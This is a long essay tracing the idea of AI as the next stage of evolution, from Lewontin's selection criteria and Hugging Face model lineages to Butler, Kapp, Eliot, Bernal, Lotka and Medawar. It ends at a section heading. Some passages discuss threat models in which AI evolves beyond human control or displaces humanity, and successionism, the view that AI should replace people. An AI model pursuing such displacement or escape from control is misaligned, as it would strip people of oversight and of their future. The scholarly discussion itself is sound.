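# AI as the next stage of human evolution, and the fear that it will displace us

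## What "next stage of evolution" means

People who call artificial intelligence (AI) the next stage of human evolution mean that technology now continues a process that biology began. Writers have argued for versions of this idea since 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler published a comparison of machines with living species. In one version, best known from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, machines extend the human body and mind. In the other, they are a separate line of beings that takes over from humanity. Many people fear this, but successionists believe AI should succeed us even if humans die out.

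In late 2026, "AI" usually means large language models and related systems, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data. People use them as chat assistants and increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because inherited variants differ in how well they survive and multiply. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) divided Darwin's argument for it into three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*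 quotes a later, simpler version by Lewontin, which lists variation, inheritance and differing numbers of offspring.

The test has exceptions. Philosophers have described populations that meet all three conditions but do not change, for example because selection keeps several variants in a stable balance. They have also described populations that change without meeting the conditions, as when two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast. The test is still a good first check on any claim that something evolves.

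Lewontin's account of evolution is useful for thinking about machines because it has few requirements. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. The individuals do not have to be organisms either. Lewontin used the example of experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube, copied by an enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a chemical that interfered with copying, a resistant mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1.

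Violins show how the conditions can apply to things that people make. *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain et al., 2015) measured 470 instruments made between roughly 1550 and 1750 in the Cremona workshops of the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families. Over that period the f-holes, the curved slits in the front of the instrument, grew about 30% longer. The paper calculates that this and smaller changes raised the sound power at the violin's lowest resonance by about 60%. All three conditions plausibly held. Hole length varied a little between violins because no craftsman copies perfectly, makers took the dimensions of new violins from older ones, and they copied the more powerful instruments more often. The growth was slow enough for accidental copying errors and selection to explain it. But makers who deliberately lengthened the holes slightly each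 time would have left much the same record, so the changes may not have been accidental. Some radical redesigns of the nineteenth century departed too far from earlier violins to be copying errors, and they produced less power.

The outline of the violin's body may not meet one condition for evolution by selection, that some variants have an advantage over others. According to Chitwood (2014), in *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin*, outlines vary and makers copied them from one another, but the fine differences do not affect the sound. No outline therefore had an acoustic advantage, and shapes could drift by chance within each workshop. The psychologist Edward Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, adds that buyers may have preferred certain shapes, in which case they were selecting outlines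 by fashion. There would have been no inheritance if every maker had worked out each violin afresh from the laws of acoustics. Violins might then have improved just as much, but by design alone.

People chose which violin variants to keep and copy, much as they choose which dogs and pigeons to breed. This kind of selection is domestication, and it does not require a plan. Wasserman quotes Darwin's remark about the fantail pigeon that the first person to favour a bird with a slightly larger tail "never dreamed" what its descendants would become.

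### Genetic and cultural evolution

The history of the violin is a case of cultural evolution, which is change over time in what people learn from one another. Masters taught apprentices how to build violins. The main difference from genetic evolution, as Mesoudi (2024) describes it in *Cultural Evolution*, is that human genes pass only from parents to children, whereas people can learn skills and ideas from parents, teachers, peers, books and the internet. Because a new technique can spread among people of the same generation, culture can change much faster than genes.

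The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports that Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin himself objected in 1999 to the idea that culture evolves in Darwin's sense. They argued that culture has no real counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that the evolutionary scheme leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain why societies change. Defenders answer that a population of tools can evolve by selection if the tools vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types become more common because they suit local needs better, even though tools do not copy themselves the way genes do. This reply works best where someone can identify what makers copied and which versions spread, and less well for something as diffuse as a religion or a political order.

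Some AI models meet the weaker standard fairly clearly. Developers often take an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular use, so models have parents and children. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Models from the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two children of one parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child, which ordinary asexual reproduction would not produce. The researchers attribute this to developers making many changes at once and tending to make them in the same direction. The "genes" in the study were only the descriptions attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, so it provides little evidence about inheritance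 in the networks themselves.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) says that models that inherit from and recombine with one another form an evolving population "in the technical sense". In his simplest mathematical model, each new learner trains on a finite sample of its parent's output. Rare abilities disappear by chance, as rare surnames disappear from small villages, and the process exactly matches the standard equations for random change in gene frequencies. Selection is a separate step, which happens when the laboratory, company or automated pipeline running the population picks which models to keep and merge.

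By contrast, *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single entities that cannot generate variants. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) likewise describes today's large language models as showing "persistence without descent": companies retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce independently. Much of this disagreement depends on whether one considers a single product that a company keeps updating, which is not a population, or the millions of modified models on a public website, which are one even if people do nearly all the copying. The human role could shrink, since AI systems now help to design later ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that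 a form of evolution will emerge as this spreads, though humans will at first still decide which systems receive computing resources.

### Why evolution has no next stage

Even if AI does evolve, "next stage" is a misleading name for it, because evolution branches rather than climbing a ladder. Humans and chimpanzees are cousins, and frogs are not an early stage of mammals. *Evolution doesn't proceed in a straight line*, an article in The Conversation by three biology scholars, traces the ladder picture to ideas older than Darwin's *Origin of Species* of 1859. The picture has also done harm. An essay in the anthropology magazine SAPIENS links it to the belief that "lower" human populations gave way to more complex ones, whom illustrators often drew with lighter skin. According to Mesoudi, social scientists of the early twentieth century abandoned evolutionary theory partly because they wrongly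 thought it implied inevitable progress through fixed stages.

The phrase also conflates replacement with descent. As the violin rose, the lute became effectively extinct, perhaps partly because it was too quiet for the growing ensembles and halls. But Nia and colleagues trace the violin to medieval fiddles, lyras, rebecs and viols, not to the lute, so nobody would call the violin the next stage of the lute. Similarly, machines could take humanity's place without descending from humans biologically. They might still inherit from us culturally, through the human writing on which developers train them, but that is a different kind of descent and needs its own argument.

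Two literal meanings of the phrase avoid these objections. One is that AI adds a new evolving population to the world. Mesoudi raises the open question of whether it is a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution. The other is that humans and AI might undergo what biologists call a major transition, in which formerly independent units come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes this way, and single cells joined into animals and plants. The word "stage" is partly justified here, because animals could not have formed before cells existed. But a lineage does not have to go through such a transition, and most bacteria still live as single cells.

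The rest of the phrase is metaphor. People often use it to predict that machines will become the most capable or most powerful things on Earth. Sometimes they use it as praise, with "next" meaning "higher". Biology by itself supports neither reading.

### Extension, merger and succession

"Next stage" may refer to any of three relations between humans and machines. One is extension, in which a technology adds to or amplifies a capacity that a person already has, as a telescope does for sight. Rainey observes that tools and language have changed how humans live and reproduce but still depend on the populations that sustain them. New telescopes, for example, exist only if people build them.

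In a merger, two parties become so closely joined that they act, or evolve, as one unit. The standard biological example is the complex cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It arose when ancient microbes that had lived separately combined, and the partners now reproduce together. A person who wore a telescope on their head all day would not have merged with it in this evolutionary sense, because their children would still be born without one.

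Succession means that a separate line takes another's place instead of adding to its powers, as the violin replaced the lute. A line can become separate without replacing the one it came from. Rainey's example of a line that broke away from its makers is transmissible cancer, such as a venereal tumour of dogs. The tumour began as a dog's own cells, which escaped the controls on their growth and now spread from animal to animal as a lineage with its own mutations. It lives at the expense of dogs but has not replaced them.

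An AI system could move from one of these relations to another. Rainey warns that people may fail to notice a merger because its future parts first appear as ordinary tools. Extension may also harm people other than the user. For example, software that makes one translator much faster may leave another without work.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI as a stage of evolution often mix up three questions: whether AI's development is evolution, whether AI will displace people, and whether that would be good. Displacement here means that humans lose their leading role, either by dying out or by surviving but losing control.

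The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts that AI systems evolve through some form of selection but denies that this by itself makes them selfish or dangerous. On his view, the danger depends on the selection pressure and who controls reproduction. Dogs, for example, have evolved under human control for thousands of years without taking over. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues add in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding could go wrong too, because breeders who judge complex systems by their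 behaviour may miss rare and catastrophic failures. Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that judging systems this way carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what went on inside their animals.

Showing that AI does not evolve would rule out one route to displacement but leave others open. Rainey considers, among other possibilities, a powerful AI that coordinates or regulates human affairs and never reproduces. It would fail Lewontin's test because it would have no offspring or rivals, but people could still lose control to it.

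Whether an outcome is good is also a separate question. Fitness means leaving more copies, and something that leaves more copies can be worse by any ordinary standard. Lewontin describes a strain of the mould *Neurospora*, known as poky, in which abnormal mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy, replace the normal ones, apparently by suppressing them. The dog tumour is successful in the same sense. If AI did outcompete humanity, that would not show that it deserved to. Someone can also think that a world of machine minds would be better than ours and still doubt that it will ever come. A successionist and a person who fears extinction might agree on every fact about how AI develops and differ only over whether anyone should try to stop it.

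## Machines as successors and as limbs, 1863 to 1879

In 1863, while running a sheep station in New Zealand, Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper predicting that machines would replace humanity. Two years later he wrote in the same newspaper that the prediction was mistaken, and that machines are extra limbs of the human body.

People had compared machines with living things before. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor's history of self-reproducing machines, quotes the novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, who in 1844 wrote with awe of "machines making machines" in Manchester. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, explained natural selection with boats. Owners give an old boat a new rig or rudder and keep the versions that best suit each use. In time one early boat gives rise to skiffs, sloops and scows, while the forms in between disappear.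 But Gray noted that boats would pass on their variations as cattle do only "if boats could engender".

Butler understood the theory he was borrowing from Darwin. In December 1862 he published a dialogue explaining it through the cats that settlers had brought to New Zealand. The cats multiplied by eating the quail, and once the quail ran out, only the strongest and most cunning cats would survive the famine. The posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914) includes the dialogue and a note in which Darwin, who did not know the author, recommended it to a magazine editor as a clear and accurate account of his theory.

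### The letter of 1863

Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. He began by contrasting the slow development of animals and plants with the rapid development of machines, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, which had followed the animal kingdom as animals had followed plants. Naturalists could sort machines into genera and species, trace the links between them and look for useless organs left over from their ancestors. His example of such an organ was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, a shrunken remnant of the broad, flat base that kept the hot bowl of early pipes off the table.

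Butler thought machines evolved by domestication, with their usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays for animals and plants. He thought this process was faster than natural selection but more prone to mistakes, and that its speed explained why machines have fewer useless leftover features than animals. He also thought machines could progress by becoming smaller. Watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

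Butler then asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were building it. He wrote that engineers were giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He predicted that in the course of ages humans would become "the inferior race", weaker than the machines and worse at controlling themselves, since the machines would feel no greed, jealousy or shame.

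The prediction assumes that machines can keep improving without reaching any important limit. Butler had used a similar assumption to defend Darwin in the dialogue, where he told doubters that they could not reject the theory without showing a limit to how far species vary. That was a fair demand when the question was whether known kinds of variation could add up to a camel or a pig. It is less persuasive about machines, because no one had shown that the kind of self-regulation found in a steam engine could add up to intellect, and Butler did not explain how the trend he saw would lead there.

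Samuel Butler expected the machines to rule kindly. People would become to them what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off domesticated than in their present "wild state". He thought machines would treat people well because they would still need them to supply fuel, make repairs, deliver their young and turn their dead bodies into new machines. If every animal in Britain except humans died and foreign trade stopped, he wrote, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines would fare as badly or worse without people. He allowed that machines might eventually grow reproductive organs, because people would like nothing more than "a fertile union between two steam engines" and were already working towards it.

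Butler argued that machines would treat people well because they would need them, but he still expected machines to rule, just as British farmers ruled the sheep they needed. Pointing out that machines need us is therefore not enough to refute his prediction of human servitude, which already assumes that they do.

The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to the primeval condition of the human race. Butler added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun.

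### The reply of 1865

Butler returned to England in 1864, and in July 1865 he published both sides of the argument. On 1 July a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his letter. On 29 July *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria", which is Latin for roughly "drunken night-thoughts". Butler opened this essay by confessing to a glass of hot whisky and water. He then argued against his own earlier letter, saying that "a previous correspondent of this paper" had been wrong to regard machines as living creatures that would triumph over mankind.

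Butler now argued that the limbs of other animals had changed over millions of years through forces they neither controlled nor understood, while humans had learned to add limbs outside their bodies on purpose. He called the human a "vertebrate machinate mammal", a backboned animal equipped with machines. In his account, the change began with an ape that carried a stick. Carrying it for millions of years made the ape's descendants walk upright, and they then found the stick useful for beating their younger brothers and as a lever. Butler had no evidence for this history, but it added an idea missing from his 1863 letter, that tools can alter the bodies and minds of those who use them.

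On this view, a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a man's memory "goes in his pocket-book". Bees have no hands and have never learned to attach new limbs, so their civilisation seems to stand still from one century to the next. Human civilisation cannot stand still because people keep changing their own physical powers.

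Butler also described how the new limbs pass from one generation to the next. People are the children of their parents, but also of "the plough, the spade, and the ship", because they grow up in a society that already has them. Ancestors added the limbs, natural selection preserved them and later generations modified them. Taylor compares this with two ideas from modern biology, the extended phenotype and niche construction. An extended phenotype is the effects of an organism's genes beyond its body, such as a beaver's dam. In niche construction, organisms alter the environment that then selects among them. Niche construction is the closer match, since no gene specifies a spade. Butler was mostly describing cultural inheritance, which meets Lewontin's conditions if groups with better tools flourished and handed them on.

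If tools are limbs, people who can afford more of them have bigger bodies. Butler wrote that the main varieties of humanity were now the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschild banking family were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. By this reasoning, a rich man who could sail from New Zealand to England whenever he liked had legs that a poor man lacked. Butler was partly joking, and admitted that he would not like to commit himself to all of this. He also ranked whole peoples by their equipment and called those with few tools "scarcely human", so the essay still treated evolution as a ladder, though it otherwise explained human differences by what people own.

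### Both sides in *Erewhon*

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), rival authors argue the two views. The narrator visits a country whose people long ago destroyed their machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. In his 1901 preface to the novel, Butler traced the attack on machines to his 1863 letter, and a further discussion of them to the later article, of which he no longer had a copy.

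*The Book of the Machines*, the first of the novel's three chapters on the subject, starts with consciousness. It imagines someone looking at the young Earth, when it was only a hot ball with a cooling crust, who would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. It then offers two possibilities. If things that seem to act mechanically, such as a potato sending its shoots towards a cellar window, have some trace of consciousness, then the better machines have it too. If they have none, then humans descended from things without consciousness, and the descendants of machines could acquire it in the same way. This argument shows that conscious machines are possible, but not whether they are likely. The chapter adds that the danger lies not in any existing machine but in "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else.

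The more awkward difficulty was that machines do not seem to reproduce. Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that a watch differs from a living thing because it cannot make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. The Erewhonian author answers that machines help to make nearly all other machines. In passages that Taylor discusses, the Erewhonian author also points out that flowers rely on bees for pollination and that ants in a colony divide up the work of reproduction. He argues that a complicated machine is more like a city or a society than a single animal. On this view, the people in an engine factory are part of the engines' reproductive system, as bees are part of a flower's. But flowers have long needed bees without coming to rule them, so the comparison makes machine reproduction easier to accept but machine supremacy no more likely.

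The treatise also considers the objection that an engine has no will, whereas its driver can stop whenever he pleases. The final chapter, *The Machines*, replies that the driver stops where his employers have told him to. He obeys because they provide him with food and warmth, which the engine also needs. The difference between man and machine is therefore mostly one of degree, and it is shrinking because engineers keep the improvements that help engines cope with emergencies.

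Butler then has the author attack the most comforting part of the 1863 letter. The author complains that some people think domestication under the machines would suit us very well, and he repeats their reasons in nearly the words Butler had once used, whether seriously or in jest. They expect the change to come so gradually that nobody will feel insulted, and they think most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. The author does not deny that people might be comfortable, but he cannot bear the thought of anything surpassing his race, just as he would lose all self-respect if he learned that one of his remote ancestors had not been human. A reader who accepted Darwin would have to laugh at this, because humans do have such ancestors and most people who know it keep their self-respect. The comparison therefore defeats the author's argument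 against succession, and Butler leaves open whether a better one exists.

The author grants that giving up machines would hurt people. Steam has allowed the population to grow, and suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of people to feed without adding any food. He still demands the destruction of every improvement of the previous three hundred years.

Only one writer makes a serious reply, and he repeats much of "Lucubratio Ebria". He says that when a man digs with a spade, the shaft is an added bone and the iron plate a new form of hand. His own fear is that machines might make people so equal in power that those with weaker bodies would survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body became as useless as the knob on the pipe. On the limb view, then, human beings could decline without being replaced, because their natural faculties would wither. McLuhan later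 called a similar loss amputation.

The Erewhonians decide that the opponent of machines has the stronger argument. They destroy all the inventions of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they agree on after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

Some reviewers took this as mockery of Darwin. Butler denied it in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, calling the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and saying he had first developed it for fun. In the novel he wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd claim plausible, and he had in mind *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. He repeated the denial in the preface to the second edition but did not name the book, hinting only that it misused analogy. In a second letter, of 30 May, he told Darwin that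 the new preface made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

Butler had reason to play down the theory when writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended. But he had also rewritten and enlarged the 1863 letter twice, which suggests it was more than a joke to him. The limb view probably mattered more to him. In 1901 he recalled that it had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit*, which he still considered sound. Whatever he intended, his warning about analogy applies to his own letter. The pipe and the watch show that designs descend from earlier designs, but not that machines will one day rule the people who design them.

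### Kapp's organ projection

Ernst Kapp, a German schoolteacher of history and geography, turned the view of machines as limbs into a general theory. According to *Operations of Culture*, an essay on Kapp in the journal *Grey Room*, he had emigrated to rural Texas and read Hegel there. Brey (2000) notes in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* that Kapp's *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877) was the first work presented as a philosophy of technology.

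Kapp called his theory organ projection. He held that people unconsciously give their tools the form and function of their own organs, and recognise the resemblance only afterwards. He pointed out that the Greek word *organon* first meant a part of the body and later a tool. For Kapp, the hand was the most important organ because it is itself a tool, is the model for other tools, and makes them.

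Kapp argued that tools copy parts of the body. A forearm with a clenched fist is a natural hammer, and in a stone hammer the wooden handle lengthens the arm and the stone replaces the fist. A bent finger becomes a hook, a hollow hand a bowl, a stiff forefinger with its sharp nail a drill, and a row of teeth a saw. Even the steam-driven mill depends on millstones, which took over the work of the molars. Kapp supported these comparisons with the linguist Lazarus Geiger's research on the roots of words, which traced the names of tools back to activities of the body.

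More complex devices are a harder test of the theory, because their inventors often knew nothing about the organ they were supposedly copying. Anatomists of Kapp's day explained the eye by comparing it to a camera obscura, a dark box in which light from a small opening throws an upside-down image on the back wall. Kapp thought they had this backwards, and that the camera was an unconscious copy of the eye, which people could use to understand the original. He likewise saw telegraph cables as copies of nerves, carrying signals across a country instead of a body. The comparison was already common, and Kapp listed many anatomists who had made it, according to Urbanomic's *Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit*. He took its popularity as further proof, but physiologists could equally have borrowed a handy image from engineers. Later critics have also named many devices that fit the theory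 badly, such as fishing nets and electric lights.

Butler considered a train a limb because it does the work of a foot, but Kapp expected a tool to share the organ's form as well. Kapp also cared more about what people learn from their tools than about the power they gain. Grigenti (2016), in *Ernst Kapp*, describes organ projection as humanity's only way to become self-aware, since people come to know themselves through what they have made.

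This left little room for a successor. In their introduction to Kapp's text, Jan Hölting, Ute Lehmann and colleagues explain that he considered humans the highest point of organic development and thought no artificial copy could surpass the living original. He also credited whatever a machine achieves to the person whose intelligence built it. But the theory does not strictly require that conclusion. Even if every machine took its form from the human body, some could still become independent, as children become independent of their parents.

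### Machines that need no breeder

Around 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall, then a young fellow at Cambridge, described a machine that would evolve without human breeders. His paper "Ye Machine", written for a discussion club, was not published until 1994. In Taylor's reconstruction, the machine contains many wheels. Whenever two of them turn together, the machine joins them with a light band, which tightens each time they turn together again. Later, when one wheel turns, it tends to turn the other. The machine can learn in this way that two things go together, much as a dog learns to associate a footstep with dinner.

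Marshall then supposed that the machine could build others like itself. Accidents would make the copies slightly different, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. This process has variation, inheritance and unequal success, so it meets Lewontin's conditions without anyone having to choose which machines survive. Marshall imagined a very powerful machine digging its own coal. He thought that natural selection could give such machines sympathy and a moral character, whereas the Erewhonian treatise doubted that it would ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. Marshall's proposal was a thought experiment, and he did not explain how one machine would build another.

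The novelist George Eliot wrote a bleak version of this fear in "Shadows of the Coming Race", the second-to-last chapter of her final book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Theophrastus, the narrator, argues with his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation". According to Small's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Theophrastus starts from a machine at the Bank of England that could tell almost instantly whether a gold coin was underweight. He then imagines machines that draw correct conclusions, and worries about people who live by "the humbler kinds of work". Trost looks forward to machines freeing minds for higher things, and says they are slaves that need human care: "When we cease, they cease." Theophrastus is less sure, because a machine might one day gather its own materials, repair its own wear and reproduce by splitting or budding, after which natural selection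 would drive people out altogether.

Small reads the chapter as a satire on both men, neither of whom reasons well. Theophrastus leaps from a coin-weighing device to universal automation, and then from machines that reproduce to human extinction. The second leap skips a step, because machines that reproduced would displace people only if they also outcompeted them for something both needed, such as land or fuel.

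Eliot's most original contribution is the idea that consciousness could be lost when machines succeed us. Butler's machines of 1863 had minds in "perpetual calm", but those Theophrastus imagines have no minds and do better without them, because he considers consciousness useless and thinks it slows people down. They might surpass us in every measurable skill and fill the planet with work as intricate as human language, while nothing on it felt, understood or enjoyed anything. Butler suspected that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. Taylor thinks she may have arrived at the idea independently, as she had read the *Origin of Species* within days of its publication and moved among people who were debating whether animals are machines.

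### What would decide between the two pictures

Butler's two pictures fit the same facts about the 1860s. In both, people build machines, keep the useful ones and cannot live as they do without them. The two pictures differ on what is evolving. If machines are limbs, the evolving population is people together with their tools, and a tool spreads because it helps its owners. If machines are successors, they form a population of their own and adapt to an environment that includes people.

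The 1863 letter ends with a challenge over whether people could still destroy the machines. The answer cannot settle whether machines are successors or limbs. People cannot live without a liver either, but they don't call that servitude. Being unable to give something up shows that it is important, but not that it is a separate being with its own future.

One could instead test the limb view by asking who benefits. Improvements that spread even though they left users worse off would count against it. But the answer may differ from person to person. A train serves its passengers as a foot, while the stoker who shovels its coal is one of those Butler described in 1863 as "bound down as slaves" to machines. The stoker's master may simply be the railway company, in which case the train is still a limb, but one that belongs to someone else.

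Trost's remark suggests a clearer test, which is whether machines would go on multiplying and changing if people vanished. Marshall's imaginary machine would, so it would be a separate line, but every real machine of 1879 would have rusted. The test does not detect every kind of displacement. The machines Butler imagined in 1863 ruled even though they too would have stopped without human attendants.

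The question for those machines is who chooses what gets built next. A mill owner who can refuse a new engine is still breeding machines to suit himself. If he must buy it because his rivals have, he has lost much of that choice to competition, not to the engine. The optimists whom the Erewhonian author quotes foresaw something like this when they predicted that machines would "war eternally" among themselves and that human beings would do most of the fighting for them.

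## Evolution outside the body, 1929 to 1964

Butler was at least half joking when he called tools limbs, but between 1929 and 1964 several scientists took the idea seriously. They asked how tools change, how people inherit them and where the process might end.

### Bernal's mechanical man

J. D. Bernal, a British physicist who studied crystals with X-rays, published his first book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in 1929. In the chapter on the body, he started, as Butler had in 1865, with an ape picking up an object. In Bernal's view, the first ape-ancestor to use a stone was already altering its body by adding a foreign substance to it. Clothes and spectacles were more lasting additions, but they too stayed outside the skin. Bernal thought the decisive step would come when people put machinery into living tissue. He preferred this to selective breeding, which might produce new varieties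 of humans, as it had of dogs and goldfish, but would be slow and could never overcome the limits of flesh and blood.

He argued for giving up the body on grounds of efficiency. In a civilised worker, he wrote, the limbs are "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in food. He told the rest as a fable. A physiologist breaks his neck and must choose between losing his body and dying. Surgeons move his brain into a short cylinder, where an artificial heart and lungs supply it with blood, and connect its nerves to instruments. Eventually the operation becomes a normal stage of life. People spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" human body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. After an unpleasant chrysalis stage of operations and retraining, they live on for perhaps 300 or even 1,000 years as brains with mechanical organs.

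Bernal then reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it to someone else's brain, by wire or by radio. Brains joined for long enough would act as a single organism, which could outlive its members by replacing each one that died. Later theories that treat humans and machines as a single whole return to this idea. Finally, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells, and the original human line would dwindle to "some curious relic". Bernal thus describes extension, merger and succession without a machine rebellion.

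Bernal concluded that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and that mechanical man, despite appearances, continued the true tradition of evolution. *New Man*, a short critique signed CRS, calls this "balderdash". CRS argues that ordinary people could operate the same instruments from outside, and that the brain in the cylinder would be no better than the one in the skull. It might well be worse, since brains evolved together with bodies, and even a fever can disturb thought. CRS adds that if tools are already part of the species, they can evolve while human bodies stay as they are. Bernal had foreseen part of this objection and replied that the body must sooner or later become the limiting factor, but he did not show when or why. His idea of joining brains is a better answer, because joined brains would be a new kind of mind rather than an old one with better equipment. He also admitted,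 in the chapter "Synthesis", that the psychological effects of such surgery might "wreck the whole organism".

In the last chapter, Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening. He then asked whether all of humanity would change or only a part. He noted that when some fish evolved into land animals, more stayed in the sea. Earlier aristocracies had not split the species, because either they fell or their advantages spread to everyone else. Scientists might split it, because their altered bodies would set them apart permanently. He imagined a class of experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, running the world while everyone else lived in comfort, docile but feeling free.

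Bernal saw two obstacles to a split between altered humans and the rest. Science has to recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists feel that they belong to humanity and the idea of abandoning it would shock them. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time. If there was no room for both kinds of human, he thought, the "better organized beings" would have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. He also imagined a gentler outcome, in which the altered humans would move into space and leave the Earth to the rest as "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were in one.

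This chapter contains both the hopeful and the dark versions of the idea, and they describe the same events. Bernal observed that one could see the scientists as a new species leaving humanity behind, or see "the humanity that counts" changing together and leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn" to join. Only the first description sounds like displacement, but the people in the zoo would have lost control of their future in both. In a 1968 foreword, Bernal still thought the book had value but said that its final chapters, which bring its forecasts together, needed the most alteration.

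### Lotka, Medawar and exosomatic heredity

Bernal's claim to be continuing evolution is incomplete, because his mechanical people would not pass their mechanical bodies on to their children. Each generation would start with an ordinary body and inherit only the knowledge of how to perform the operations. The American statistician Alfred Lotka and the British immunologist Peter Medawar supplied the vocabulary for this kind of inheritance.

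Lotka used the word "exosomatic", meaning outside the body, for instruments that work as parts of us although they are not attached to us. Medawar, in *Technology and Evolution*, gives the example of a surgeon who feels with the tip of a probe as if it were a finger. Lotka's 1945 paper, "The Law of Evolution as a Maximal Principle", describes exosomatic evolution, in which people adapt by improving such instruments instead of waiting for selection to improve their organs.

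Lotka also hoped to find a law that would give evolution a direction. According to The Information Philosopher's *Alfred Lotka*, he wanted a counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to increase. He had proposed a candidate in 1922. As *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* explains, he argued that organisms that harvest more energy than others can sustain larger numbers, so natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through living things. Ploughs and steam engines would fit this trend just as stronger muscles do. Scientists can measure energy flow, but it can rise without any rise in intelligence.

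Medawar applied Lotka's word to the inheritance behind the instruments rather than to the instruments themselves. *The Future of Man*, the last of six radio lectures he gave in 1959, explains the difference between the two kinds of heredity with a jukebox and a gramophone. Pressing a button on a jukebox selects a record that is already inside, while a gramophone plays whatever record someone brings to it. Medawar argued that living things are mostly jukeboxes. When bacteria seem to learn to resist a drug, for example, the drug has only brought out an ability that some of them already had in their genes. The main exception is the brain, which can take in instructions from outside. Human brains can also pass those instructions on, which creates a second system of heredity.

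People inherit information through this system, such as how to make a shoe, although they can inherit the shoe as well. They pass the information on by speech, demonstration and writing. The system is Lamarckian, because people can pass on what they acquire during their lives. A blacksmith cannot give his children the strong arms he got from forging, but he can teach them to forge, and they will grow strong arms of their own. Medawar estimated that this heredity had been important for perhaps 500,000 years, and that the instructions it carries had been changing rapidly for the last 200. He gave no figure for genetic change, which is slower because a useful mutation can spread only through descendants.

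Medawar thought that genetic evolution was nearly impossible to reverse, but that a single break in teaching could undo everything culture has achieved. Survivors starting from scratch on a desert island would be back in the Old Stone Age.

Medawar enjoyed comparing machines with species, but he thought almost nothing followed from the likenesses. Airships died out like the dinosaurs, and the useless buttons on a man's cuff are vestigial organs, much like the knob on Butler's pipe. In his view, though, bicycles "do not really evolve" but are appendages that evolve with us. He considered the comparison dangerous because earlier thinkers had used it to argue that competition between people was a law of nature, or that societies had to grow and die like organisms. He argued that because people pass on what they learn and decide through culture, no law of biology determines where society goes.

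The argument succeeds against those doctrines, but it does not prove that people are in control. Lamarckian inheritance explains where new designs come from, but not which of them spread. In *Technology and Evolution*, Medawar himself wrote that new cars and aircraft face heavy selection from consumers and "market forces". Buyers' separate decisions may add up to a result that nobody chose.

### Teilhard's noosphere

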